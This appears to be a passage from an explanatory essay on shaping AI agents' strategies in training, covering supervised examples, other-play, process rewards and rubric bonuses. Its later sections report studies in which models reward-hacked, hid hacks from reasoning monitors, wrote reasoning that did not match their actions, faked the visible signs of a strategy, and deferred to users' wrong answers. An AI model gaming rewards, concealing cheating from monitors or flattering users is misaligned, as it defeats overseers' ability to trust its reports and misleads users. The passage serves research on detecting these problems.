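Supervised examples avoid this difficulty. The developer collects successful runs that use the expected strategy and trains the model to reproduce them. ParityMNIST showed that this works directly, but that arbitrary examples can make a model forget more of its other tasks. Examples from the model itself may reduce this forgetting. A developer could ask the model to use the expected strategy, keep the runs that pass, and train it to produce them without being asked.

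The examples also influence any reinforcement learning that follows. Suppose they swap the photo agent's habits, so that it starts with clicking at 0.5 and scripts at 0.3. Under the same softmax equations, clicking now wins instead of scripts, reaching about 90% by the time the agent succeeds 99.9% of the time. With a KL penalty towards the retrained model, clicking would keep its new 5 to 3 advantage but not increase it. Developers can therefore benefit from strategy collapse if they choose the right strategy before it starts.

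### Learning conventions from games

Researchers studying cooperative games faced a similar problem before language-model agents existed. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues describe a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they pull the same lever, which is worth 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine tied levers and score 1 every time. Agents from different pairs have probably settled on different levers, so they match only about one time in nine.

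Other-play trains the agent with partners for whom the interchangeable levers are relabelled at random. The agent then learns to pull the 0.9 lever, the only one a stranger can single out. It gives up a tenth of a point to be predictable, as the agent in the near-tie example gives up two points of success.

People may follow conventions that aren't in a game's rules, such as pulling the leftmost lever. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022), Jacob, Wu and colleagues trained a model on records of human play to capture such habits. They then searched for moves that scored well, with a penalty for departing from the model's predictions of human moves. In chess and Go, this search played better than pure imitation and predicted human moves more accurately. The penalty has the same form as the KL penalty in language-model training, except that the reference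 is a model of people. When two moves tie exactly, the search chooses between them in the same proportions as people do.

For a computer agent, a comparable reference would come from recordings of users at work. The COGENT comparison showed that an ordinary language model is a poor substitute, even though it learned from human writing. Even a good model of users would capture only what they do themselves, which may not be what they want an agent to do.

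### Rewards for the process

To give a bonus for the expected strategy, the training program has to detect it. That is easy if the strategy is to use a particular tool, but harder if it is to "follow the project's conventions" or "make the change easy to undo". For the harder cases, a developer can use a *process reward*, which grades the steps of a run, or a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria that a person or model applies to the result.

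Xu describes such criteria as the missing part of an incomplete reward. A policy that is optimal for the incomplete reward is suboptimal for the full reward whenever another equally successful action would score higher on the missing part.

Rewarding a model's individual reasoning steps (process rewards) can change how it reaches an answer without much change in how often the answer is right. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind found that rewarding only final answers led to about as many wrong answers as grading each step, but that sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback. Among solutions with correct answers, their best results reduced the share with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

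A rubric like the maintainers' criteria in FrontierCode could serve the same purpose for a coding agent. One way to keep it as a tie-break is

reward = pass × (1 + b × share of criteria met),

where pass is 1 or 0. With b = 0.05, a working change that meets four of five equally weighted criteria earns 1.04. A change that doesn't work earns nothing, however well it follows the conventions. Any fault that a maintainer would refuse to merge belongs in the pass condition, since a bonus of a few hundredths can't make up for it.

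### Rewarding only the look of a strategy

Graders judge a strategy by its visible signs, so an agent can learn to produce the signs without following the strategy. If the photo agent earns a bonus for creating a list of the old names, it can create an empty file. If it earns one for writing that it will work carefully, it can write that without changing how it works.

Google observed this effect during development of its Gemini models. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the company's safety work, which includes a training run where a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts were *reward hacks*, ways to score well without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed results from the accompanying safety report:

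- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests the penalty on the reasoning caused the change. It was a small run and wasn't used to train any released model.

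The 61% fall is in the use of certain words, not in the number of hacks. The model mentioned 88.8% of its hacks at the start of training and still mentioned 63.6% at the end. If hacks became 26% more common, as the solution features suggest, the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. A developer who looked only at the wording would have concluded that the penalty was working.

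Xu recounts a similar experiment at OpenAI, in which an agent lost reward if a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The agent solved more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty, but when it did cheat, the monitor almost never detected it. A penalty that isn't aimed at the reasoning may also make cheating harder to detect there. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two runs in which models learned to hack their tests. The model with a KL penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match its actions, while the model without one reasoned openly about the hacks. With only one run of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

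Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding the effect they want instead of a sign of it. For example, a program can test the photo agent's list of old names by using the list to restore the original names in a copy of the folder, so an empty file earns no bonus. Keeping one measure out of the reward, such as a manual review of a few runs, also helps because training doesn't directly push the agent to satisfy it.

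Training can also strengthen behaviour that isn't directly rewarded. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The questions had four options, so following a suggestion that was right half the time earned more reward than guessing. An agent that earns a bonus for doing what users expect could similarly learn to defer to their mistakes, unless its training tasks include users who are wrong.

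Measurements during training could catch such side effects early. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for estimating which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer using a tie-breaking bonus would track how often the agent uses the expected strategy, as well as other traits the bonus might encourage, such as agreeing with mistaken users.
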